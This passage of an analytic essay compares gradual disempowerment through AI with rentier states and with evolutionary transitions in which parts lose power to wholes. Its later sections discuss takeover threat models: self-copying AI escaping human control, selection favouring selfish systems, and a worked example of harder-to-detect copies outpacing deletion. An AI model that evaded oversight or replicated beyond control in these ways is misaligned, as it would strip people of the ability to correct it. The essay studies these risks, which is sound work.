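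*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' dependence on their subjects helped make states more responsive. Rulers needed labour, taxes and soldiers, and the people who supplied them could ask for rights. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that men old enough to be drafted for the Vietnam War were old enough to vote. Even an autocrat needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. The paper also cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within about two generations.

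Other evidence shows that being needed is not enough to protect subjects. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-14th century, which made the surviving workers more valuable almost everywhere. They could bargain for more, but landlords also had more reason to coerce them. In England, wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared, while in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land. The historian Robert Brenner attributed the difference largely to how well peasants could organise against their lords.

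Schools are another doubtful example. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education to states' need for capable citizens, citing a 2022 study by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues that many governments expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Both motives involve dependence on the population, but only the need for capable citizens gives people more influence.

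Unlike serfs and mitochondria, Charles I's opponents met in one place, could refuse together, and controlled something the king could not easily take by force. People seem to gain influence from a ruler's dependence on them when they can withhold what the ruler needs and the ruler cannot easily get it another way.

### What happens when the money comes from oil

Oil offers a way to test this idea, because a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and their people are slower to move into jobs that tend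 to give workers political influence.

Countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, so comparing them can mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They reported in 2011 that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

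Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that such a long period hides an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries, and the money began to go to the rulers. Andersen and Ross found a harmful effect in Haber and Menaldo's own data for the years after that change. In the same year, Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a modest negative association between oil and democracy overall, though the association varied considerably between regions.

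Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse* found that oil-producing states were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. If 40 of every 100 countries without oil were autocracies, 60 of every 100 with oil would be. His later review of the research concluded that oil tends to keep existing autocracies in power. That is a narrower claim than saying oil destroys democracies, and it fits Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil. On balance, the evidence since the 1970s supports the idea that rulers who need less from their people tend to concede less to them, though there are large exceptions.

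Rulers who don't depend on their people for money may still provide for them. The Gulf monarchies of Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, have given their citizens subsidised services and many government jobs. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI output, states that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but that is a poor description of the two monarchies. Their citizens have had a good deal of representation but very little upward constraint.

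Migrants make up almost nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, so both economies would stop without them. But they can't vote, and an employer can usually replace a worker who complains. Oil revenue has reduced these governments' need for taxes but not their need for labour, and supplying that labour has given migrants little political power.

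### When a state no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce rulers' need for their subjects much more than oil does, because it could replace people as workers, officials and soldiers at once. They call the result gradual disempowerment. Firms and governments that hand more decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, and each handover may be sensible by itself, so this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

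In their argument, people now influence large institutions in two ways. They do so explicitly through actions such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence because institutions can't function without human work and thought, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income, and what the economy produced would depend less on what people wanted.

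The same change would affect the state. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, as oil revenue does in a rentier state. Automated police and soldiers could not sympathise with protesters, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians who relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the law could have little real control over it.

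A simple example separates the effects of automating work from those of automating force. A government faces a general strike. It can grant the strikers' demand at a cost of 20, wait and lose what the strikers would have produced, or break the strike by force. It chooses whichever option costs least.

| | Cost of waiting | Cost of force | Cost of granting the demand | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
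| People do the work and the policing | 40 | 30 | 20 | Grants it |
| AI does most of the work | 5 | 30 | 20 | Waits |
| AI does the policing | 40 | 5 | 20 | Uses force |
| AI does both, and has made the demand cheap to meet | 5 | 5 | 2 | Grants it |

Either kind of automation is enough to end the strikers' leverage. In the last row, the strikers get what they want anyway, because an AI economy has made it cheap to provide. This may well be realistic for food, housing or medicine. It is less likely if they demand a share in controlling the army, because the rulers could lose everything they have by agreeing, however rich the country becomes.

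Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but focus more on the people in charge. They expect companies to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first and then to replace staff further up. As AI becomes more important to production than people are, companies and governments would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, much as oil-rich states neglect citizens whose work they don't tax. Most people would lose their influence, and those who hold power at that point could keep it indefinitely because others would have no way to rise. Kulveit and colleagues think even these powerful people might eventually hand real control to AI systems.

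Using one institution to fix another may make matters worse. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live well without working, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the payments solve an economic problem by making people rely more on the government staying benevolent, just when they have less power to ensure that it does.

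### Ownership, votes and law

The strongest objection to both arguments is that people might have power without working, by owning the AI systems or shares in the companies that run them. Suppose the economy grew fiftyfold and people's share of income fell from 100% to 5%. Their total income would still be two and a half times what it is now.

How much this would help depends on what people wanted to buy. They could buy more than ever of the goods that AI could make in any quantity. But the supply of land is fixed, so buyers with 5% of all income can expect to get only about 5% of it if everyone else wants land as much as they do. Kulveit and colleagues worry about such competition for land, energy and raw materials. People would be safe if they owned enough of these scarce things beforehand and the law continued to protect their ownership.

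There are good reasons to think the law would protect people even if their work were no longer needed. AI companies would need enforceable contracts and secure property rights to deal with one another, and a government that seized one owner's assets would alarm the rest. Rich countries also protect pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. But most workers expect to grow old and many have elderly parents, which gives them a personal reason to support pensions. AI systems would have no such reason. A legal system that protects the strong from one another also does not always protect the weak. European settlers in North America had detailed property law and still took most of the continent from the people who lived there.

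Votes count equally whether or not the voter produces anything. Norway's voters kept control of their government after the oil money arrived, and other democracies might manage the same with AI. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* warned against learning much from the contrast between Norway and Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. Unlike Norway's oil, AI could also replace the officials who count the votes and the police a defeated government would need to stay in office.

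AI officials and soldiers might obey the law better than human ones, because designers could build them to refuse illegal orders and they would have no careers or families for a ruler to threaten. But this safeguard would depend on who could change the systems. Whoever controlled them could remove the refusal from all of them at once, whereas a ruler who wants human soldiers to fire on a crowd has to persuade or frighten many of them separately.

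Critics also question the sequence of events. The same reader thought that Drago and Laine's scenario depends on AI progress stopping at a convenient point, where AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous in itself, and a few rivals remain roughly equal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would give people time to adapt their institutions, whereas very fast progress could bring a sudden crisis before the gradual one was complete. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence than its comparison with rentier states. That criticism is fair, since the paper doesn't estimate how much human work an economy could lose before its government became less responsive.

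The claim that the loss would be permanent needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI does not by itself cause either. People have regained power from many governments that once seemed secure, often because soldiers stopped obeying or because people stopped cooperating and the economy stopped working. If AI ran the economy but people still staffed the army and the police, people could still regain power if soldiers and police stopped obeying.

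## Conditions under which parts kept their interests served

Unlike soldiers who disobey or workers who strike, genes and cells don't know what they are doing, but they also belong to wholes in which something keeps defection low. Ågren and colleagues looked for enforcement at every level of life, from genomes to partnerships between species, and found it at each.

### Enforcement at every level

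Their formal definition starts from the selfishness that an individual experiences. This is each partner's selfishness multiplied by how much that partner affects the individual, added up over all partners. An enforcer can reduce the total by changing its partners' behaviour, as a suppressor does when it silences a selfish gene. It can also deal less with bad partners, as a bumblebee does when it doesn't return to a plant that offers too little nectar.

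Partnerships between species are a good test because the partners are unrelated and often reproduce separately. When a wasp lays eggs in a fig without pollinating it, the tree can drop the fruit with the larvae inside. Wasps more often carry pollen in fig species that drop such fruits more readily. The bobtail squid has several ways to keep out other species of bacteria, as well as strains of its light-producing partner that invest in their own growth instead of light. This enforcement seems to remove nearly all selfish behaviour among the squid's bacteria, even though each generation acquires them afresh instead of inheriting them from its parents.

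Ågren and colleagues also built six models, covering cases from early replicating molecules to flowers and pollinators. In each, selfishness spreads when nothing opposes it, and enforcement can then evolve under a wide range of conditions, though less readily when enforcing reduces fitness. The models show that enforcement is plausible at every level, but not how often it arose.

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agreed that enforcement is central but objected to the review's use of the word. They also complained that the review does not distinguish between changing a partner's behaviour by helping the partner and by harming it. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) replied that neither point had merit.

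The breadth of the term barely weakens the finding that living things widely suppress selfishness. But for weak parts, it matters whether enforcement works by helping partners or harming them. A legume can favour root nodules with helpful bacteria because it has nutrients to give, while harming a partner usually takes strength or numbers. A part with nothing to give and neither strength nor numbers can't enforce anything either way.

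In many of the review's examples, a stronger party controls a weaker one, as the squid controls its bacteria. Ågren and colleagues note that unequal power makes enforcement easier, because a single powerful party can do it. They add that a majority can do it too, and this is the more promising option for the parts of a stronger whole.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Who constrains whom | Means | Capability gap | How long it has lasted | How it fails |
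|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in a genome | Most genes constrain a selfish few | Fair inheritance, suppressors | Small, since both sides are genes | At least 1.7 billion years in sexual species | Suppressors arrive late or never |
| Mitochondria in the complex cell | Mainly nuclear genes constrain mitochondria | One-parent inheritance, restorers, control of copying | Wide: nuclear genes encode about 99% of mitochondrial proteins | About 2 billion years | Mitochondria abolish pollen or spread defective copies |
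| Cells in a body | Healthy cells and inherited safeguards constrain mutant cells | Single-cell start, cell death, immune attack | Small between cells, very wide between a cell and the body | Over 540 million years in animals | Cancer, especially late in life |
| Workers in a colony | Workers constrain one another and the queen | Eating eggs, controlling larval food, killing queens | Small between workers and queen | Over 100 million years in ants | Rebels lay eggs that police can't recognise |
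| Genes and brains | Selection on genes constrains brains | Inherited drives, fewer offspring for those with harmful ones | Very wide | About 540 million years | Culture changes behaviour faster than selection can respond |
| People in states | Subjects constrain rulers | Withholding taxes, labour or obedience; voting; revolt | A state is far stronger than one person, but consists of people | About 5,000 years, with many interruptions | Rulers find other money, workers or soldiers |

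In the first four cases, most of the constraint falls on other parts. Of these parts, workers have the most influence over the whole.

Only the last two rows clearly show a weaker side limiting a much stronger one, and neither is reassuring, because genes have constrained the most capable brains least well and rulers have often escaped their subjects' control. But these cases don't show that a wider gap between the two sides always makes a constraint end sooner. States are young for reasons unrelated to the gap, and the genes of most animals have constrained brains far more capable than themselves for a very long time.

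Nejad Kourki lists bottlenecks, policing and a reproductive division of labour as mechanisms that align the interests of parts. The six conditions below concern when these mechanisms work and when parts don't need them. Six cases can't prove a general rule, especially since several conditions often occur together. But one clear exception is enough to show that a condition is unnecessary, or insufficient by itself.

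### The whole can reproduce only through its parts

A transition in individuality makes the parts dependent on the whole. The parts are protected when the whole also depends on them, in that it can't reproduce without copying their genes.

Body cells have this protection and do well. Mitochondria have it only in females, which is why mitochondrial mutations that abolish pollen can spread.

Humans show that the condition isn't sufficient. People still can't have children without copying genes, but they can choose to have few children or none. Genes benefit when people reproduce, but the condition doesn't guarantee that people will reproduce enough. Citizens benefit even less from the condition, because a state can last for centuries without reproducing.

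### Most parts share an interest

One of the models in the enforcement review shows why a shared interest matters. Molecules copy themselves inside an early cell, and each can use a catalyst to make extra copies at the others' expense. A molecule can also block the catalyst, but this leaves it less time to copy itself. If blocking helps the cell as a whole, it spreads as long as its burden is smaller than that of the same investment in copying. When Ågren and colleagues removed only the benefit to the cell, blocking could never spread. They conclude that a shared interest does not prevent conflict but does make the whole worth protecting.

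Biologists disagree about how much conflict new wholes had to overcome. Jacobus Boomsma argued in a 2022 book that conflict played a minimal part in the origin of bodies and insect colonies. If two parents stay together for life, a daughter is as closely related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring (0.5 in both cases). She then passes on at least as many copies of her genes by helping her mother as by breeding, provided she can raise at least as many siblings as offspring.

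Bourke accepts this calculation but points out that family members' interests can still conflict over other matters. If a termite worker replaces her mother as queen, she exchanges siblings for offspring, to which she is equally related (0.5). But the other workers now raise nieces and nephews (relatedness 0.25) instead of siblings (0.5), and the old queen gets grandchildren instead of children. This conflict requires workers that can mate outside the family and stay in the nest. Boomsma thinks the ancestors of such colonies could not do this, while Bourke doubts that they were so closed from the start. Whichever is right about the history, parts whose interests align in one decision may conflict over another.

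A conflict over one trait can worsen other traits that all parties have an interest in improving, according to *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*. For example, a mutation that shifts an ant colony's sex ratio in the workers' favour might spread even if it also made them slightly worse at foraging, which benefits nobody. The problem is smaller when mutations affect each trait separately, because selection can then improve foraging without disturbing the sex ratio.

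### Suppression costs less than the harm it prevents

The biologist Steven Frank put this condition into a simple model in 1995. Members of a group divide a common product in proportion to how selfish each is, but the product shrinks as average selfishness rises. Without policing, selfishness settles at 1 − *R*, where *R* is the average relatedness in the group. Complete policing saves the whole product but takes an amount *C* from each member, and it evolves if *C* < 1 − *R*.

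In Frank's model, selfishness would destroy three-quarters of the product of a group with a relatedness of 0.25. Policing that used up 0.4 of the product would leave members with 0.6 instead of 0.25, so it would evolve. In a group with a relatedness of 0.75, members would keep 0.75 without policing, so the same policing would make them worse off. Later critics argued that Frank's assumptions made policing particularly likely to evolve, but the comparison still illustrates why close relatives have less need of it.

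Genomes fit the condition fairly well, since they can tolerate weak distorters indefinitely when suppressing them would do more harm. However, a benefit to the group isn't enough if the individuals who must do the suppressing would lose by it, as when nobody would attack a bully alone. The burden of suppression can also change over time. Ågren and colleagues suggest that a lineage may go through several kinds of enforcement before one that imposes little burden arises.

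### The constraining side adapts fast enough

When both sides change through mutation and selection, the constraining side can often keep up. For instance, insects have evolved suppression of male-killing *Wolbachia* within a few generations. Genes and brains seem to be an exception to this condition, because most animals' brains have continued to serve their genes even though brains change much faster.

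Genes have kept their interests served partly because most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so a faster brain does not move steadily further from what its genes prepared it for. Genes also settle some matters in advance. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in mammals. Birth and nursing release the hormone oxytocin in the mother, which triggers the release of dopamine and natural opioids in her brain. These help her learn and become attached to her young, so she doesn't have to work out from scratch whom to care for.

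The condition therefore needs to cover whether changes last, not only how fast they occur. An ordinary tumour's adaptations die with its host, however fast they evolve. The Tasmanian devils' transmissible tumour and human culture both pass their changes on, and they have been much harder to constrain.

### The whole cannot replace its parts

How hard a part is to replace does not reliably determine whether its interests are served. Honeybee workers have considerable influence, and the colony has no substitute for them. Parliament also had considerable influence over Charles I, who could not easily replace the taxes it controlled. But mitochondria have almost no influence even though animals can't do without them, because the cell can discard any particular lineage of them. The body constantly replaces many of its cells but still spreads their genes, and this serves their interests.

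Partnerships between species suggest that influence depends on how easily each side can find another partner. A fish that visits a cleaning station can stay away after the cleaner bites it, which gives the cleaner a reason not to bite. Aphids that feed honeydew to ants in return for protection are in a weaker position, because the ants may leave or even eat them if they supply too little. Parts of a larger whole similarly have leverage only if they can withhold something and survive doing so for longer than the whole can.

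### Many wholes compete

Competition removes wholes that their parts have damaged, such as worms with defective mitochondria in a large population. But it favours wholes that grow, reproduce or last, which helps the parts only if the same things benefit them. A honeybee colony does better by stopping nearly all its larvae from becoming queens, against the larvae's genetic interests. Many states kept serfs through centuries of competition with other states. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, identifies competition as the reason firms and governments hand decisions to AI. Competition also can't correct a problem that affects every whole at once, such as low fertility throughout a species that has no close rival.

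For parts that do well without any power, the first condition seems the most important, provided that they benefit through reproduction. People want much more from a state than descendants, so they need leverage. The cases suggest that leverage requires a shared interest, a way to act on it that doesn't demand too much of any participant, and something the rulers can't get elsewhere.

### The lineages that survived

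Bourke points out that biologists can't observe lineages that conflict drove to extinction. The stability of living species is therefore weak evidence of how often conflict destroyed others.

Suppose 1,000 lineages each had a 5% chance of collapsing from internal conflict in every million years. After 100 million years, about six would remain. A biologist who studied only these survivors would see that suppression had worked in every one for 100 million years, although it had failed in more than 99% of the original lineages. Each survivor would still have a 5% chance of collapse in the next million years. If some lineages had instead been safer from the beginning, they would make up most of the survivors, and the survivors' future risk would be lower than the average collapse rate of the original group implies.

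There is also a bias in the other direction. Ågren and colleagues note that the most effective enforcement is the hardest to see, because hardly anyone defects. Researchers who only watch undisturbed groups could easily miss it, so experimenters sometimes have to induce defection. When they prevented superb fairy-wrens from helping at the nest, breeding males punished the idle helpers. When they arranged for a subordinate banded mongoose to breed without the dominant females, other mongooses killed its young.

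Biologists underestimate how much living groups rely on enforcement when it is invisible, and they overestimate how reliable it is because groups where it failed have gone extinct. The second error matters more to anyone who has only one attempt. Recent outbreaks, such as the devils' tumour and the Cape honeybee's invasions, are valuable evidence because researchers can watch them before knowing how they end.

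### Selection may do the constraining

In several rows of the table, the parts do very little. For example, selection, rather than any action by the genes, limits what brains do. The second column is therefore not a list of agents that control one another.

Selection can start to shape a whole before its parts have evolved a way to hold it together. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* considers simple groups of cells living around reeds in a pond. The reeds keep the groups apart, and if some groups die while others start new ones, selection acts on the groups much as it acts on organisms, with the cells as "unwitting players". Traits that help groups reproduce can then evolve, including some that later hold the groups together without the reeds.

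Other parts do intervene physically, as when workers eat eggs or suppressor genes silence distorters. But these abilities also came from selection, which does not guarantee the parts' welfare. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* notes that the processes that produced complex bodies also allow cooperation among cells to break down when conditions favour defectors.

This weakens the biological cases as evidence that parts can restrain a whole. Usually they show that a selection process restrained both, in a way that happened to suit most of the parts. In Rainey's bacterial experiment, for example, the slower-growing strain did nothing to protect itself and persisted because of how the experimenters chose survivors. People in states are the main exception, because they can foresee a danger and organise against it. With AI, too, much depends on who decides which systems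 to copy and which to discard.

### How parts lose abilities

Many parts become simpler as the whole becomes more capable. Besides mitochondria and body cells, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point to insect castes with smaller brains. They also report that social mammals living in groups of closer relatives tend to form fewer coalitions and have smaller brains for their kind.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, explain this partly by the needs of the whole. Intelligent parts may be more useful, but "simpler units are more easily controlled", and parts that can innovate can also find new ways to defect. This interpretation is reasonable, but the parallels don't show that control was the cause, because McShea's explanation, that parts lose equipment that has become wasteful within the whole, predicts much the same losses.

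Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared hundreds of ant species in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers in ants*. In 95% of the species, workers produce no offspring in a normal colony with a queen, but they are physically unable to reproduce in only 42%. Workers can produce only sons in another 47%, and both sexes in 11%.

The first ants' workers could probably mate but did not reproduce while a queen was present, although the estimate of their abilities is very uncertain. Their descendants usually lost the ability to reproduce in steps, first becoming worse at sexual reproduction, then able to produce only sons, and finally sterile. Workers therefore seem to have stopped using the ability long before they lost it.

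Larger colonies favoured the loss of workers' ability to mate, though one of the tests found no such link for complete sterility. This is possibly because a worker in a large colony has little chance of replacing a dead queen, so she loses less by being unable to mate. If so, workers lost an ability that rarely benefited them, and nothing had to simplify them in order to control them. The colony may have become more stable as a side effect.

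The loss makes parts more vulnerable if their situation changes. A worker that can mate may be able to take over when the queen dies, but a sterile one can't. But such losses are not always permanent. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete sterility evolved about 17 times in ants and disappeared about 20 times. People have kept more of their independence than any of these parts.

### How wholes come apart

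In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten argues that internal conflict can undo a transition in individuality, an event Patten calls a major reversion. The paper proposes two measures of how united a whole is. Fitness unity concerns how much harm conflict among the parts could do, and trait unity concerns how much the parts' best strategies differ.

The harm a conflict does to the whole depends on more than how far the parts' interests diverge. Suppose two sets of genes in a plant would benefit from very different flower colours, but pollinators visit both colours almost equally. The conflict would do little harm. If the genes instead benefited from slightly different rates of cell division, and a small increase caused fatal tumours, even that minor conflict could kill the plant. Patten suggests that a whole with enough internal conflict may stop being an individual and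 become a compromise among competing agents. On this view, it can lose its unity while staying physically intact.

There is more evidence that wholes can dissolve than that conflict usually causes this. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* notes that some multicellular populations have returned to life as single cells. In its model, simple multicellular life cycles with specialised cells evolve in response to a stressful environment and can later disappear, even though the stress stays constant and every mutation is beneficial. Such a reversal can happen without conflict among the cells if a simpler way of life works better. Turner and colleagues mention termites, aphids and thrips that have lost their soldier castes, and ants that became social parasites without workers of their own.

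Complex bodies are much harder to break back up into independent parts. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* treats the transition to such a body as normally irreversible, since a cat's cells can't go back to living alone, and describes the Tasmanian devils' tumour as a rare case in which cells regained some autonomy. It also notes that parts can gain or lose a common interest as the mechanisms that link their reproduction change.

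*Contextual organismality* suggests that the more durable wholes are those whose parts keep cooperating, with little conflict, under very different conditions. Human cells meet this standard, even though pregnancy and autoimmune disease can increase conflict in the body. Slime mould cells do not, because they build a stalk together only in particular circumstances. The standard is more demanding than longevity, since a partnership may last a long time simply because nothing has disturbed it.

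Parts rarely regain their former position when the whole ends. Slime mould cells can go back to feeding alone because they never lost the ability. The devil tumour's cells outlived the animal they came from, but they still need the body of a living devil, and nearly all of that first animal's other cell lines died with it. Mitochondria could not return to independent life because they no longer have most of the genes it requires.

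## Who controls the copying and selection of AI systems

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost control of its own copying when nuclear genes took over the machinery that replicates its DNA. People have similar control over AI systems, because developers decide which models to train, copy and retire. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems play a substantial and growing role in designing their successors, but that people will, at least initially, allocate computing power and so determine which lines of AI grow. Whoever chooses the survivors can shape a population without understanding how its members work, as farmers did with cattle for thousands of years. Control over copying and selection may therefore be the strongest constraint people now have on AI.

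### Selection imposed from outside

Selection can act on groups that cannot yet reproduce as groups, if something outside them supplies the missing features. Biologists call this ecological scaffolding. Reeds in a pond provide it by keeping mats of cells apart, and the experimenters provided it in Rainey's test with red and green bacteria.

In that test, the experimenters, not the bacteria, kept the communities in separate wells, chose which ones survived, and sampled each survivor to start two new communities. An even mix of the two strains glowed yellow, and the slower-growing red strain lasted only where they chose the yellowest wells.

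At first the new communities did not closely resemble their parents, because the strains did not interact and the samples were small. A sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed well has a 27% chance of containing fewer than 45 red cells or more than 55, and green's faster growth then shifts the mix further. Rainey imagines a community in which a mutant red cell interacts with the green cells and steadies the mix. If half of this community's offspring closely resemble it, but only a tenth of other communities' offspring resemble their parents that closely, its line produces five times as many yellow descendants per round and soon replaces the rest.

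Rainey therefore predicts that, under continued selection, communities would come to maintain an even mix on their own. In mathematical models, such interactions kept offspring similar to their parents even after the modellers removed the scaffold. The experiment did not reach that stage, and its communities stayed yellow because people kept choosing yellow ones.

Developers likewise keep AI systems helpful partly by selecting helpful versions. The experiment suggests that a trait maintained this way can disappear once people stop selecting for it, if it slows growth and nothing else maintains it. A different concern, based on the models, is that a population that no longer needs its scaffold also no longer needs the people who provided it.

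### A person and an inherited device

Rainey argues that a scaffold could also turn a person and an AI device into a single evolving unit. People vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Personal devices vary too, because their algorithms adapt to their owners, but they don't reproduce. A law could change that by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each of their children. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, selection would act on the pair.

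The device would depend on its owner from the start. The owner could manage without the device at first, but Rainey expects selection on the pair to make people dependent on their devices quite quickly, after which the law might become unnecessary. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, and worries that a state or a religious group could alter what children receive for its own ends.

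Rainey distinguishes AI from hammers, which people also pass on and come to rely on. In Rainey's view, a hammer barely responds to its user, while AI learns from people, influences them immediately, and might eventually help determine what it passes on.

A greater difficulty is that companies replace AI software far more often than once per human generation, which lasts about 30 years. If a family's device got a new model every year, and each replacement preserved 80% of what made the device distinctive, only about 0.1% would remain after 30 years. If every family's device worked in much the same way, selection among families would have almost no variation to act on, and the companies that supplied the updates would decide what the devices were like.

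Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) extends the idea from personal devices to whole societies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they point to. AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, people's behaviour becomes training material for AI, and people rely on AI for memory and decisions. In the future Rainey and Hochberg describe, people could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. According to Bownds's summary of their argument, also titled *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), competition between cultures might then become competition between combinations of a culture and its AI.

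Hochberg says this would be neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening, because in many past transitions the parts lost autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life resulted. This is true of the wholes, but it is little evidence of how people would fare as parts, since a stable whole can be good or bad for its parts.

### When a lineage's own product becomes part of it

AI differs from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion in that people made it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces something new and later incorporates it into its own system of reproduction. Most new things a lineage produces, including tools and language, affect evolution without becoming part of a new individual. A body's product can also escape and become an independent lineage, as transmissible cancers have. In experiments with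 simple groups of microbes, by contrast, mutant cells that began by exploiting a group ended up founding new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies.

Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might combine.

| Route | What reproduces | What selection acts on | What happens to people's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that have no offspring | People | People, in conditions that AI helps to create | They reproduce separately, but their success depends more on fitting in with the AI |
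| Separate lineages of AI in partnership with people | People and AI | Increasingly, the partnership | Each side keeps some autonomy, and their interests may conflict |
| AI inherited within families | The person and the AI together | The pair | Each comes to depend on the other |

Rainey places language models in the first row. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models have "persistence without descent". The third route is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out how to recognise such a transition and does not predict one.

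If the merger did happen, Rainey expects people to lose autonomy, as the parts have in every known transition. Evolutionary theory also gives no reason to expect that the lineage that started the merger would control the result. Selection would favour whichever component coordinated the whole best, and people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

Businesses may be a more realistic example than families. Firms compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring that resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system, somebody could copy that system to a new site and hire staff to work with it. Markets would then favour firms that copied themselves reliably, and Rainey expects such firms to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

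This version offers people less protection than the inherited device does. A family with a device can multiply only by having children, so human genes spread whenever the family and its device succeed. A firm that copies its AI multiplies by hiring, which spreads nobody's genes and lets the firm replace any employee. The firm would need people in general but no particular person, and mitochondria show that being needed in this way gives little influence.

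Little of this integration has happened so far. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) grades the ways in which people and AI can think together. AI that organises or retrieves information for people is common, and stable routines in which each side responds to the other are emerging. The strongest grade, in which people and AI jointly maintain and revise a shared memory that guides what they do, is "not established". These grades concern thinking rather than reproduction, and either could advance without the other. They also show why heavy use isn't enough for integration, since someone who would be lost without a navigation app may still choose the destination.

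### Breeders and ecosystems

AI might also become dangerous as a separate population, without merging with people. In the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favour selfish systems.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires copying, inherited variation and differences in success. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

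Tierra is a small, contained program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of parasites. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish copying reliably produces cheating and deception, even in very simple systems.

An evolving AI would not have to be more intelligent than people to harm them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals. A system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need. It could evolve much faster than an organism, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve their own design instead of relying on chance mutations. Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or at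 least dominate humans in a new major transition.

Müller and colleagues propose limiting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception. Above all, they want AI reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Their reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

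A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a million copies of a harmful program are loose, and one of them has a change that makes it harder to find. In each round, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of those with the change. Each survivor then becomes 20 copies.

| Round | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,999 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
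| 1 | 200,000 | 10 | 200,010 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 100 | 40,100 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 11,600 |
| 5 | 320 | 100,000 | 100,320 |

The defenders seem to be winning for three rounds, because the total number of copies drops by 99%. Without the resistant copy, they would have eliminated the program in about nine rounds.

The calculation also shows that control doesn't have to be perfect. The defenders win if every variant leaves fewer than one successor per copy on average, so here they would have to delete more than 95% of each variant's copies. But software is easy to copy, and if each survivor made 1,000 copies, they would have to delete more than 99.9%. The demand for absolute control is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary.

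### Domesticated or feral

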